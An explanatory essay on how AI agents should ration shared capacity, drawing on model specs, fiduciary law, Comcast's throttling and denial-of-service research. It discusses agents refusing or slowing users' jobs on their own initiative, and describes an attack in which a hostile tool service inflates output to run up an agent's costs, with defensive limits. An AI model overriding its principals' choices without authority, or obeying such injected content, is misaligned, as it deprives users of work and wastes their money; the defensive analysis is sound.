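The order can change with the circumstances. A user who needs a result tomorrow loses nothing if the job waits until tonight, but loses a lot if the job is slowed until it takes a week. Shrinking a job is mild only if it still covers everything the user wants. An agent that reads only half the archive to save capacity hasn't carried out the request, so it needs the owner's consent first.

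### The archive job overnight

On an ordinary morning, a scheduler that allocates equal shares would let the archive job run at 430,000 tokens an hour without delaying anyone who uses the assistant. But suppose the documents are on an old records server that can deliver 200 documents an hour and has no quotas. Between nine and five, staff at the public counter request 190 an hour to answer people's questions.

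At 5,000 tokens a document, the archive job would request 86 documents an hour, while the server has room for only 10 more. By noon, someone at the counter would have to wait (86 − 10) × 3 ÷ 200 = 1.14 hours for their file. The scheduler would not intervene, because it counts only tokens.

The agent therefore shouldn't start the job at nine. It can't shrink the job much either, because the owner wants a complete index. Throttled to ten documents an hour, the job would take seven and a half working days. The agent asks when the owner needs the index. The owner needs it by nine the next morning, so the agent suggests starting at midnight, because starting at five in the afternoon would delay staff who work late. At night, the job can read 200 documents an hour, using the assistant's full 1,000,000 tokens an hour, and finish at three. If the job needed twice as many tokens as expected, it would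 still finish at six.

If the owner had needed something by noon, the agent could have offered to index the 30 most important documents at ten an hour. If that wasn't enough, the agent would have had to ask whoever is responsible for the counter, because either the owner or the public would lose out.

### A request the agent should refuse

Suppose a user who wants a building permit asks the agent to book every free appointment at the permit office for the next two weeks, so they can pick a convenient one later and cancel the rest. The office offers 30 appointments a day, or 300 in ten working days, and its booking system sets no limit per person. At 1,000 tokens a booking, the job would need 300,000 tokens, a tenth of what the archive job uses, so no token cap or scheduler at the workplace would flag it.

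Throttling wouldn't help, because 300 bookings would shut out everyone else even if the agent made them slowly. Deferring them would only shut people out later. Cancelling the extra appointments afterward wouldn't help anyone who had already given up or missed a deadline. The agent should first ask whether there is a reason for so many bookings, since an architect with twelve clients may well need twelve appointments. If the only reason is convenience, the agent should refuse to block the calendar, book the one appointment that suits the user best, and offer to look for earlier ones that open up.

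In this case, the agent can estimate the harm with some confidence, since the calendar shows how many appointments are left. The harm from most requests is harder to estimate, and an agent can mistake legitimate heavy use for abuse.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, required a model to minimize side effects and favour methods that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. A model could start helper agents only with authorization, and those helpers had to stay within the same limits as the agent that started them. OpenAI also prohibited models from accumulating computing power as a goal in itself.

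These rules all favour restraint, but OpenAI's examples of side effects were mostly actions such as buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files. The list included the time and money a user can spend on generating tokens, but not the time of other users waiting for the same processors.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. It now wants models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, consider the circumstances of the people affected and follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also expanded its guidance on side effects. This guidance could apply to a heavily used assistant or a permit office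 with few appointments.

OpenAI has made its rule on side effects easier to override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the company moved the rule from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can change, to the user level, where a user's explicit instruction overrides it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but an analysis by the AI model Opus suggested it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

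A user of a shared assistant could tell the agent to ignore any disruption to colleagues, who would then have to wait. An operator can prevent this, because OpenAI's chain of command ranks the instructions of an application's developer above those of its users. Mowshowitz also describes a new rule that a model shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that has to slow down therefore can't let a helper send the same requests at full speed.

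Anthropic calls its equivalent for Claude a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* explains that Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and used terms normally reserved for humans, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. A considerate assistant would presumably take account of nineteen waiting colleagues if it knew about them. But good character doesn't determine whether they may have to wait five minutes or an hour, so an operator still has to set the maximum wait. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

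### The agent rarely knows the load

The calculations for the archive job used figures that an agent normally doesn't have, such as the 570,000 tokens that colleagues want or the 190 documents that the counter requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly notes that a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction. An agent that guesses the load will sometimes delay a job while the processors are idle or run it at full speed in the busiest hour.

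The internet solved much the same problem decades ago. A computer that sends data has no information about the other computers using the same line. When a router along the way is full, it drops packets, or marks them if it supports explicit congestion notification. The receiving computer reports the losses or marks to the sender. As Briscoe notes, TCP, the standard software for sending data, halves its rate when it detects congestion. A network operator can also set routers to start marking packets before the line is full, so that senders slow down before delays begin.

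A workplace assistant could use such load signals. Suppose the operator's software marks every reply while total demand is above 90% of capacity. An archive job with thirty helpers would drop to fifteen after the first mark and to seven if the marks continued, then add one helper for each minute without a mark. The agent would not learn what any colleague was doing. To schedule a deferred job, the agent also needs a forecast, which the operator can provide by publishing average demand for each hour of the week.

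Outside services give the agent weaker evidence of its effect on others. If a website delivers the first page in 0.3 seconds but takes three seconds for the twentieth, the agent may be overloading it. Slowing down is a sensible precaution that inconveniences the user little. Some public offices publish their current waiting times, which give the agent a rough idea of how much another hundred letters would lengthen the wait.

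Load signals work only if providers report them honestly. Briscoe acknowledges that a network provider could profit by overstating congestion, but expects competition to limit this. An AI provider that charges a flat fee would be similarly tempted, since it saves money whenever its customers' agents hold back requests. An operator should therefore check a provider's signals against the response times its own users get.

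### The authority to ration

Even an agent with perfect information may have no right to decide who has to wait. OpenAI gives a general reason for caution. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The 2025 Model Spec told models never to refuse a request unless the chain of command required it, and not to act as enforcers of morality. An agent that turns down the archive job on its own initiative substitutes its own ranking of twenty people's needs for a decision their employer could make.

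Case-by-case judgement can also treat people unequally. Two colleagues who submit the same job could get different answers because one described it more persuasively. OpenAI argues that specific written guidance reduces variation between similar requests and makes a model's behaviour easier to understand.

The objection is stronger against refusing than against the milder responses. An agent that reads three restaurant websites instead of 1,000 still finds its user somewhere to eat, and follows the instruction in a less disruptive way, as OpenAI's guidance on side effects recommends. But deferring a job changes what the user gets. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec models should not treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has made. So even if the archive's owner would probably agree to an overnight run, the agent should ask, unless the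 operator has already decided.

An operator can settle it with a written policy. The workplace might adopt these rules:

- The agent may start any job that makes nobody else wait more than two minutes.
- During office hours, it runs larger jobs only at the rate that others leave free. It moves them to the night if the user's deadline allows.
- On an outside website that states no limit, it opens at most one page every ten seconds.
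- It books one appointment for each person who needs one.
- If two people's deadlines conflict, the office manager decides.

The 2025 Model Spec suggested keeping a record of what an agent may do on a task, including the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. An operator could add the maximum delay the task may cause other people. A program could then check the agent's actions against the record, and the same limit would apply to all thirty helpers together. For the archive job, the record might allow a delay of two minutes and set a deadline of nine the next morning.

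With such a policy, the agent has less to judge. It estimates effects that the scheduler can't measure and applies limits that the operator has chosen. This is easier to defend than letting the agent decide whose work matters, because staff can read the policy, challenge it and expect the same answer as their colleagues. No policy covers everything, so the agent also needs a default. If a job like the 300 bookings could do serious harm that can't easily be undone, the agent should wait and ask the operator. Otherwise it should go ahead in the least disruptive way it can find.

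An operator has authority only within its own organisation. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents governed by a single organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet, which has no central authority. The workplace can decide how its twenty staff share an assistant and a records server. It can also stop its own agents from blocking the permit office's calendar, but only the permit office can limit everyone else's agents.

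## Leaving the choice to the user

If the permit office is the only party that can limit everyone's agents, perhaps agents should leave all rationing to whoever runs the shared resource. On this view, an agent should do what its user wants, within the law and any published limits. It may point out that starting an archive job at nine in the morning would delay nineteen colleagues. If the user still wants to start then, the agent runs the job, and the operator's scheduler determines how much capacity it gets.

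### Loyalty to the user

The law already treats people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and lawyers, as *fiduciaries*, who must put the client's interests ahead of their own. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. The agent can't bill the client for $10,000 and keep the difference.

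Good motives don't excuse an agent's disloyalty to its user. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants a phonograph for under $500. The AI agent finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive because its seller is committed to ending animal cruelty. The agent acquired that value in training, and the user pays extra for a cause they didn't choose. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where this would break the law. An agent that slows the archive job without asking similarly makes its user wait for other people's benefit.

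The user's silence doesn't authorize this either. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains, a fiduciary may not exploit gaps in the client's instructions to benefit a third party without the client's consent. A user who asks for an index without mentioning colleagues hasn't agreed to let them go first.

The provider may also have its own reasons for wanting restraint. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers owe fiduciary duties to people who use an assistant over a long period, because developers control how the assistant behaves and users can't check whose interests it serves. A conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if it harms nobody. For example, a trustee may not invest the trust's money in a business she has a stake in, even if the investment pays off.

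Lange is mainly concerned with assistants that keep people talking, but the argument also applies to assistants that do too little. Under a flat fee, users can't tell whether a job is being slowed to make room for colleagues or to cut the provider's costs. Lange would require the developer to eliminate this conflict of interest, or at least keep it from influencing decisions, for instance by separating the teams involved. The staff responsible for computing costs would then have no say in when agents hold back.

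An assistant that owes loyalty to two people can't use loyalty to settle a dispute between them. The nineteen colleagues use the same assistant, and their employer is a principal too. Lange doesn't address conflicts between users who can't all be served at once, leaving them for later work. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational agents should advise users rather than act as moral authorities, but may refuse egregious acts, and that it matters whether the harm falls on the user or on others. The case for loyalty is therefore clearer for an assistant that one person pays for than for one that twenty people share.

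### Users and the limits they were promised

If an operator allows each person 50,000 tokens an hour, someone who uses all of it every hour is taking nothing that the operator promised to others. An agent that holds this person to 30,000 has in effect imposed a second, unpublished limit that the user can't plan around.

A related principle appears in *The Internet is for End Users*, which Nottingham wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on internet standards. The board wants standards to favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, such as network operators or equipment vendors. Its model is the web browser, or "user agent", which stands between a person and a website and gives the site only limited access to the person's computer. People can change browsers fairly easily, so developers have a reason to consider their needs. EFF,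 a digital-rights group, welcomed the statement and wrote that "the user decides, not them", referring to technology giants and data brokers.

But the dispute over the archive job is between users. For such conflicts, Nottingham recommends minimizing harm, looking for alternatives that avoid a trade-off and, if there are none, documenting the reasons. The board also counts people as end users if a system affects them indirectly, such as someone in a photograph the system processes. By this definition, the nineteen colleagues are end users, and so are the people waiting at the public counter for a file. The principle protects the archive's owner against a provider's self-interest, but it doesn't give the owner priority over everyone else.

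*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) contrasts agents that serve the companies running them with "agent advocates", which the user controls. Companies can enforce their own rules, legitimate or not, with the same techniques that make models refuse harmful requests. The more of a person's online activity passes through one agent, the more the company behind it can monitor and prevent. A company could then present a restriction that suits its business as consideration for other users. An American internet provider has already done something similar.

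### Comcast's secret throttling

In 2007 customers of Comcast, the second-largest broadband provider in the United States, noticed problems with BitTorrent and similar programs, which let people share large files by sending pieces directly between their computers. Comcast first denied slowing any traffic. In October the Associated Press tested connections around the country and found that the company was cutting them off. When one customer tried to send a file, Comcast's equipment sent each computer a message to end the connection, forged to look as if it came from the other.

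Comcast then said it interfered only when the network was congested. But one customer found that Comcast cut about 40% of their BitTorrent uploads, regardless of the time of day. In July 2008 the company admitted that its interference didn't depend on congestion. It also had a commercial interest in interfering, because people could use BitTorrent to watch videos that competed with its own on-demand service.

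More than 20,000 people complained about Comcast's practice to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. In August 2008, three of the five commissioners voted to condemn it. The FCC's *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation* (2008) accepts that providers have to manage their networks, but finds that Comcast's method didn't fit its stated purpose. It affected people based on which program they used, regardless of how much capacity they used. Jon Peha, an engineering professor, compared this to blaming a traffic jam on the blue cars. David Clark of MIT testified that Comcast was "imposing a value judgment on the consumer".

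The FCC pointed out that Comcast could instead have charged the heaviest users extra, slowed them down whatever program they used, or worked with the software's developers. It also found that Comcast's secrecy had added to the harm, because customers blamed the software for a problem Comcast had caused. The company's terms of use mentioned limits on speed, but no customer could have told from them that Comcast treated certain programs worse than others.

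The FCC ordered Comcast to disclose its old and new practices within 30 days and to end the interference by the end of the year. Comcast said it was gratified that the FCC had found nothing to justify a fine, and noted that it had already set itself the year-end deadline.

In April 2010, after Comcast had already complied with the order, a federal appeals court set it aside. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Tatel (2010) wrote for the court that the FCC had failed to show it had legal authority over the company's network management. The court didn't consider whether the throttling had been reasonable, so the decision neither supports nor undermines the FCC's reasoning on that point.

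### Slowing heavy users whatever they send

By the end of 2008 Comcast had replaced its old method with one that ignored what people were sending. Bastian, Klieber and colleagues (2010), in *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System*, describe how it worked. About 275 households shared each connection for downloads and about 100 shared each one for uploads. The system checked them as follows:

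1. A connection counted as nearly congested if average use over 15 minutes exceeded 70% of its capacity for uploads or 80% for downloads.
2. The system then looked for customers on that connection who had used at least 70% of the speed they paid for, on average, over 15 minutes.
3. It gave those customers' traffic lower priority in the affected direction.
4. It restored their normal priority once their use had stayed below 50% of their purchased speed for about 15 minutes.

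The gap between 70% and 50% kept the system from switching customers back and forth between the two priorities. Someone who paid for 22 megabits a second had to average 15.4 to count as a heavy user, more than six times what a typical video stream needed. Customers who paid for more speed could use more before the system slowed them.

Lower priority had no effect unless the connection filled up, and even then the delays were usually short. Comcast's equipment sent out data every two milliseconds, so a packet that missed its turn fifty times arrived a tenth of a second late. In the largest trial, in Colorado Springs, the system lowered the priority of 22 of 6,016 customers (about 0.4%) on an average day.

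In theory, other customers' traffic could have filled the connection and left the heavy users with no bandwidth, but Bastian and colleagues never saw this happen. The fourth step also offers some protection, because a user who gets no bandwidth soon falls below 50% and regains normal priority.

Comcast could not trace any complaints to the system. However, Bastian and colleagues worked for Comcast, and a customer with a slow web page might not have known the cause. One of the group later confirmed to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, that Comcast no longer uses the system.

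Comcast owned the network, so its example doesn't directly settle what an agent may do. But it supports leaving rationing to the owner, since Comcast could protect the neighbours without judging anyone's purposes. It also weakens the argument for leaving everything to the user, because the fairer system still limited heavy users, even though they had paid for the speed they were using.

### Demand that the operator can see

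Another possible advantage of rationing by the owner is that shortages stay visible. Bastian and colleagues report that Comcast added capacity when usage reached certain levels. If a connection was often congested but no customer on it counted as a heavy user, ordinary demand had probably outgrown it, which was a further reason to expand.

Suppose the workplace buys more capacity when average use during office hours exceeds 80%, and the colleagues use 57%. If agents quietly move every large job to the night, average use stays at 57%, no matter how many people have to wait until the next morning for results they needed that day. The operator sees plenty of spare capacity and doesn't buy more.

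This objection applies to silent restraint, but an agent can hold back without hiding the demand. It could record each postponed job's size, the length of the delay and whether the user missed a deadline. This record would be more informative than the usage figure, which would reach 100% even if the archive job only used capacity that nobody else wanted. Expansion also takes time, so someone has to ration the existing capacity in the meantime. Bastian and colleagues note that adding capacity often involves substantial physical work, and a public office has to train new officials.

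### What a lawyer may not do for a client

Lawyers show that loyalty can coexist with duties to outsiders. They must represent their clients vigorously, but Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure restricts what they may file. Under the text reproduced by EDRM, a legal-technology organisation, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that they are not doing so for an improper purpose, such as to harass an opponent, slow the case down or "needlessly increase the cost of litigation". The US Supreme Court has described the rule's aim as deterring baseless filings and curbing abuses.

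The rule doesn't stop a client with a serious claim from bringing a case that occupies a judge for months while other people wait. The lawyer lets the court manage its calendar, but may not waste the court's time.

An agent that followed the same standard would refuse to send an office a hundred letters just to slow it down. It would accept the archive job, which has an honest purpose, but it would still have to consider whether the job would burden others needlessly. A daytime run makes sense if the owner needs the index by noon. But if the owner doesn't need it until the next morning and midnight would work just as well, running it at nine delays other people without helping the owner, so loyalty gives the agent no reason to prefer nine.

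This standard removes much of the disagreement with impact-based refusal, since both approaches avoid harm that brings the user no benefit. They differ when restraint would disadvantage the user. A lawyer pursues the client's interest within the rules, even when that harms others, whereas an impact-based agent weighs that interest against the harm to others. The 300 permit appointments are a harder case, because blocking the calendar gives the user a small convenience. Erickson's criteria of severity, likelihood and effect on others would favour refusing, so an agent shouldn't rely on the lawyer's standard alone.

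The standard matters most where the owner has set no limits. On the old records server, an agent that considered only published limits would run the job during the day and keep people at the counter waiting. If it also tried to avoid needless disruption, it would run the job at night.

An operator can't rely on the threat of punishment to restrain a software agent, so it has to enforce the agent's limits another way. The 1983 changes to Rule 11 relied on judges to deter abuse by punishing it, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. But Riedl and Desai point out that software agents can't face the financial and criminal penalties that human agents can.

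### What users should be told

Users should be told about the limits they are asked to accept. Comcast's customers didn't know about the throttling, so they couldn't respond by changing their habits or choosing another provider. The FCC wanted companies to describe their practices in terms a customer of ordinary intelligence would understand. Lange's duty of candour similarly includes giving users advance notice of important changes and explaining how those changes affect them. A provider should therefore announce lower weekly limits before they take effect.

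Before starting a large job, the agent should tell the user how many tokens the job will probably use and when it will finish. For the archive job, it might estimate 3,000,000 tokens but warn that the total could be twice that. It should also tell the user if the job would use half of their monthly allowance.

When a job slows down, the agent should tell the user whether the cause is the provider's rate limit, the operator's rules, an outside website or the agent's own decision, because a different person can fix each one. The agent can do this without describing anyone else's work, for example by saying that colleagues are using most of the assistant's capacity. If the provider saves money from the slowdown, the agent should disclose that too, much as Erickson proposes stating a conflict of interest at the top of a message. Users would soon stop reading notices about every brief pause, so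 the operator could require them only for delays of more than two minutes.

The agent should also offer alternatives, such as a smaller job or a later start. Bastian and colleagues acknowledge that Comcast's system didn't tell users' software about congestion, so the software couldn't respond to it. An agent that receives a congestion signal can ask whether its user would rather wait until the evening.

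Finally, the user needs to be able to appeal to a person with the authority to change the limit, because an agent that reconsiders its own decision may repeat the same mistake. The answer has to come quickly, since the user may have a deadline that day. Lange suggests that developers preserve their reasons for changing an assistant so that others can review them later. An operator could likewise record every long delay, including the rule that caused it and the load at the time. These records might show that the same department always ends up waiting.

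### The archive job when its owner decides

Suppose the workplace adopts Comcast's thresholds and limits each person to 600,000 tokens an hour. At 9 a.m. on an ordinary day, the agent tells the archive's owner that the job would finish at about 4 p.m. if it started now, or at about 5 a.m. if it started at midnight. The owner chooses to start now because they want to check the index before going home.

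The archive job requests 600,000 tokens an hour and the colleagues request 570,000, which together is 170,000 more than the assistant can process. By a quarter past nine, 42,500 tokens of work are waiting, so a new request takes about two and a half minutes to start. Total use is now above 80% and the archive job has used more than 70% of its owner's limit, so the system puts the colleagues first. They soon stop waiting, and the archive job continues at the remaining 430,000 tokens an hour. This is still above 50% of the limit, so the job keeps its lower priority until it finishes at about four. The agent tells the owner about the change but doesn't need to slow anything down itself.

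If the owner needs the index by noon, the agent can say at once that this pace is too slow. At 430,000 tokens an hour, it can process about 258 of the 600 documents in three hours. The agent offers to start with the most important ones and explains how to ask the office manager for priority. It states the deadline and the likely delay to colleagues in the request so that the manager can decide within minutes.

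The thresholds don't cover every situation. Three people who each requested 400,000 tokens an hour would together exceed the assistant's capacity, but none would reach the 420,000 at which the system lowers someone's priority. Comcast might have taken this as a sign that it needed more capacity. The workplace could also lower the limit for each person or switch to equal shares, but the operator would make that decision.

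## Telling a heavy request from an abusive one

Comcast's second system slowed heavy users whether or not they had done anything wrong. Fixed caps and equal shares also ignore intent, so they treat an employee with a large archive the same as someone who wants to shut other users out. This matters little if the result is a slower job. But if the agent refuses a request, the user gets nothing, so a rule that allows refusals needs a more reliable way to tell abuse from honest heavy use.

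### Denial of service without an attacker

The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* defines the term as preventing authorized access to a resource or delaying time-critical operations. "Time-critical" can mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. The definition doesn't mention intent, so the archive job that kept nineteen colleagues waiting until noon caused a denial of service for anyone whose work was urgent, even though its owner only wanted an index.

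*Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) defines an attack by its intent, as an attempt by one or more machines to keep a victim from doing useful work. But Handley and Rescorla say nobody can, even in principle, distinguish a sufficiently subtle attack from a flash crowd, which is a sudden rush of honest visitors. Misconfigured programs and broken connections can exhaust capacity too. They therefore recommend designing systems to withstand every kind of overload, first by providing enough capacity for the highest legitimate demand an operator can foresee.

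### Small requests that cause a lot of work

Attackers benefit when a request takes much less work to send than to fulfil. Agents widen this imbalance. The archive's owner can start a job of 3,000,000 tokens with one short sentence, so an attacker wouldn't need to send a flood of messages.

A *denial-of-wallet* attack does financial damage by running up a bill that the victim has to pay. Quotas limit the bill, but Handley and Rescorla point out that an attacker can use up a website's daily traffic allowance so that the hosting company suspends the site. A workplace's monthly token budget is open to the same attack. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), a guide from a software-security organisation, covers both kinds of damage. Its recommendations include quotas, time limits, a maximum number of queued actions, and systems that keep working partially when overloaded.

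The user who sends a heavy request may be the victim of an attack. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a user gives an agent an ordinary task and the agent consults an outside service that an attacker controls. The service returns more text than the task needs and encourages the agent to continue. Because the agent rereads the conversation at every step, the user pays for the extra text repeatedly. In a small test, 400 extra tokens in the first answer added about 400 tokens to each of the next three model calls. When every answer contained the extra text, the three calls grew by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens.

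In the main experiment, which used models from six families, the most extreme session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call contained. Of the 69 attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues could price, 51 cost more than ten cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of nine ordinary sessions cost more than 2.5 cents. The user did not cause the attack costs, so an agent would be wrong to blame the user for them and refuse further requests.

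### Limits on growth, steps and spending

Zhang and colleagues built four checks into the program that runs the agent. The program applies them before each new model call, and the agent can't override them. At the middle of three settings, they work as follows:

1. Input size: a single call may read at most 20,000 tokens, and a whole session at most 50,000.
2. Growth: the conversation may not grow by more than 10,000 tokens in one step. Growth of more than 2,000 tokens also triggers the check if it is over three times the length of the first input.
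3. Steps: the agent may take five steps with tools in a row, make three tool calls per step and make fifteen in total.
4. Spending: once the session has cost more than ten cents, the program makes no further calls.

In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the checks stopped every one at all three settings. The growth check usually acted first. Without it, five of the six kinds of attack cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before another check stopped them. In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's size limit blocked the other two before they reached the checks.

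The growth check interrupted only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, but the fixed limit on steps interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs of eight to twelve steps, each at the sixth step. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule to restrict further steps only when the conversation was growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 jobs, though the spending limit cut off seven of them. The four checks together still stopped all 41 attacks.

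A flexible budget can help with that. In another test, the program raised the limit from ten cents to 13 and then 16 when it confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones. Agents finished 22 of 24 jobs, compared with 13 under the fixed limit, which had interrupted nine jobs after they passed nine of their ten milestones. Because the flexible budget was also larger, the test doesn't show whether checking progress worked better than just allowing more money.

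The archive job would fail these checks at once because it has 600 documents to read and is allowed only fifteen tool calls. At $1 per million tokens, it would cost $3, almost as much as the most expensive attack. An operator therefore has to set limits for each kind of job. Six hundred calls are normal for indexing an archive but suspicious for summarizing three letters, and a record of the approved task would let the program tell these apart.

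*Loop detection* looks for repetition instead of size. The simplest version compares each tool call with earlier ones and stops the agent when, for example, the same call has returned the same result three times. This would catch an agent that accidentally repeats one search all night but miss one that rewords the search each time, and it could interrupt a legitimate job that checks every minute whether a file has arrived. Progress is a better sign. For the archive job, the program itself should count the documents in the index, because a faulty agent or a hostile service could report progress that never happened. Zhang and colleagues exclude such reports for this purpose.

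Some defences work without anyone deciding whether an attack is happening. One is to replace old tool results with short factual summaries. Keeping the full text made sessions 21 to 36% more expensive than summarizing or deleting it. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. Agents whose old results were deleted succeeded in 2 of 12 cases with each provider.

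Few developers have adopted such limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools and found at least one of the four kinds of safeguard in 17. Only one project limited costs. These counts may understate users' protection, since the program running the agent can impose its own limits. The maintainers of one widely used toolkit replied that this program should be what limits the data returned to the model.

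### Making the requester do some work first

Sending a request often takes less work than fulfilling it, and a server can reduce this imbalance by giving the sender some work. Juels and Brainard (1999), in *Client Puzzles*, illustrate this with a saboteur who books every table in a restaurant under false names, much as an agent could book every appointment at the permit office. Suppose the restaurant has 40 tables, accepts bookings up to a day ahead and asks every caller to solve a puzzle that takes an hour. A guest can easily solve one, but a saboteur working alone can solve only 24 in a day, which leaves at least 16 tables for others.

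For computers, Juels and Brainard use a *hash function*, a calculation that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse.

1. The server hashes a secret number together with the time and the request. The result is X.
2. It hashes X to get Y.
3. It sends the client Y and most of X, leaving out k bits.
4. The client tries different values for the missing bits until the completed X gives Y.
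5. The client returns the solution with the time and the request. The server uses its secret to calculate X again and checks the answer.

On average the client needs

attempts ≈ 2^(k − 1)

A puzzle with 20 missing bits takes the client about 524,000 attempts on average to solve, while the server calculates only a few hashes. Each additional bit doubles the client's work. The server doesn't have to store anything while it waits, so unanswered puzzles can't fill its memory. It can also issue puzzles only during an attack and make them harder as the attack grows.

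Puzzles don't require judging anyone's purpose, but they measure computing power, which varies widely among honest people. Handley and Rescorla object that puzzles disadvantage people with slow computers, while attackers can use thousands of hijacked machines. Engineers have still kept returning to the idea. *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Venhoek, Bokslag and colleagues, 2024) proposed it again for encrypted web connections.

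If a permit office required an hour of calculation for each booking, someone with 60 processors could make 300 bookings in five hours, while an applicant with an old phone might need all day to make one. Tests that are easy for people and hard for machines would keep out an agent booking a single appointment for a blind user as well as one booking 300. The office would do better to allow one booking per person, which requires it to know who each person is.

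### One person with thousands of accounts

Douceur proves in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can pose as many parties, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. An employer can act as that authority for its own staff, and a public office can check identity documents.

Suppose the archive's owner had twenty accounts and each of the nineteen colleagues had one. In a busy hour, the owner would get 20 of 39 equal shares, or 51% of the assistant instead of 5%.

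An abuser can use a very large number of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from Claude to train their own models, an average of only about 670 answers per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The laboratories wanted to copy Claude rather than exhaust its capacity, but an attempt to exhaust capacity would be just as hard for a provider to detect.

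Anthropic says a prompt like those these accounts sent "may seem benign on its own". It identified the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods or sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. An agent that handles only one conversation can't compare accounts, so the provider has to.

Honest people can produce traffic that looks abusive, as when thirty students on the same school network ask nearly the same question the evening before a deadline. *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Nygren, 2016), an earlier version of the web-encryption proposal, notes that honest and malicious users can share an internet address, which makes limits per address unreliable. Such limits also work poorly when many machines each send only a little traffic.

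In early November 2026 OpenAI began to restrict how many paid accounts people could use with one device or payment card. A few days later, many users complained that the company had closed their accounts, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Shared and resold accounts were prominent among those affected, but some people said they had used their accounts only for themselves. OpenAI had not explained the closures, so it is unclear how many were mistakes. The article also describes an earlier mistake, in which OpenAI apologized to a security researcher and restored the account after eleven days, which would be too late for someone with a deadline the same afternoon.

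A provider may also describe unauthorized heavy use as malicious. In February 2026 Google suspended people who had connected OpenClaw, an independent agent program, to its coding tool Antigravity. Some paying subscribers also reported temporary problems with Gmail. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that a Google engineer blamed "malicious usage" for a sharp decline in service quality. OpenClaw's users typically automated tasks such as managing email, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*. The suspended users had broken Google's terms to get subsidized capacity, which is a good reason to cut off that access but weak evidence that they meant harm. Google also had a commercial interest in restricting OpenClaw, because its rival OpenAI backs the program.

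### FairServe

*Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Microsoft researchers to restrain abusive users without penalizing everyone with a large job. They analysed one day of Microsoft Copilot traffic, covering millions of requests to 34 applications. At least 99% of users sent fewer than 100 requests a minute, but the highest rate was around 10,000. Normal use also varied between applications. In some, about 80% of users stayed below 100 tokens a minute, while in others only 20% did. A single limit for all applications would therefore restrict many people for normal use.

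About 27% of requests belonged to interactions that needed more than one model call. If a provider stops such an interaction halfway, the user gets no answer, and Khan and colleagues found that more than 30,000 tokens of completed work could be wasted. They also found that three applications accounted for 99.93% of throttled requests, and that not all throttled users were abusive.

The FairServe system counts requests per user and per application but acts on the counts only when the memory for conversations is overloaded. During an overload, it blocks a new interaction if the user or the application is over its limit. Interactions that have already begun can continue, though their next calls may have to wait.

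FairServe also decides whose request to process next. Like the Virtual Token Counter, it gives priority to the user who has received the least service, but it measures service relative to what is normal for the application. If requests usually take 10 tokens in one application and 50 in another, 5 tokens count as half a request in the first and a tenth in the second. FairServe finishes interactions in progress before it starts new ones.

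| | Limit on requests per minute | Virtual Token Counter | FairServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users delayed by long queues | about 86% | about 10% | 0.93% |
| Interactions that led to a final answer | 85.36% | no throttling | 100% |
| Input tokens processed per second | 11,155 | 12,190 | 12,248 |

The limit on requests per minute stopped 21 times as many interactions as FairServe did and wasted an average of 15,660 tokens, while FairServe wasted none in this test. In a smaller comparison of three applications, the application with the shortest requests got answers to 2 of its 448 requests under the per-minute limit, 73 under the Virtual Token Counter and 80 under FairServe.

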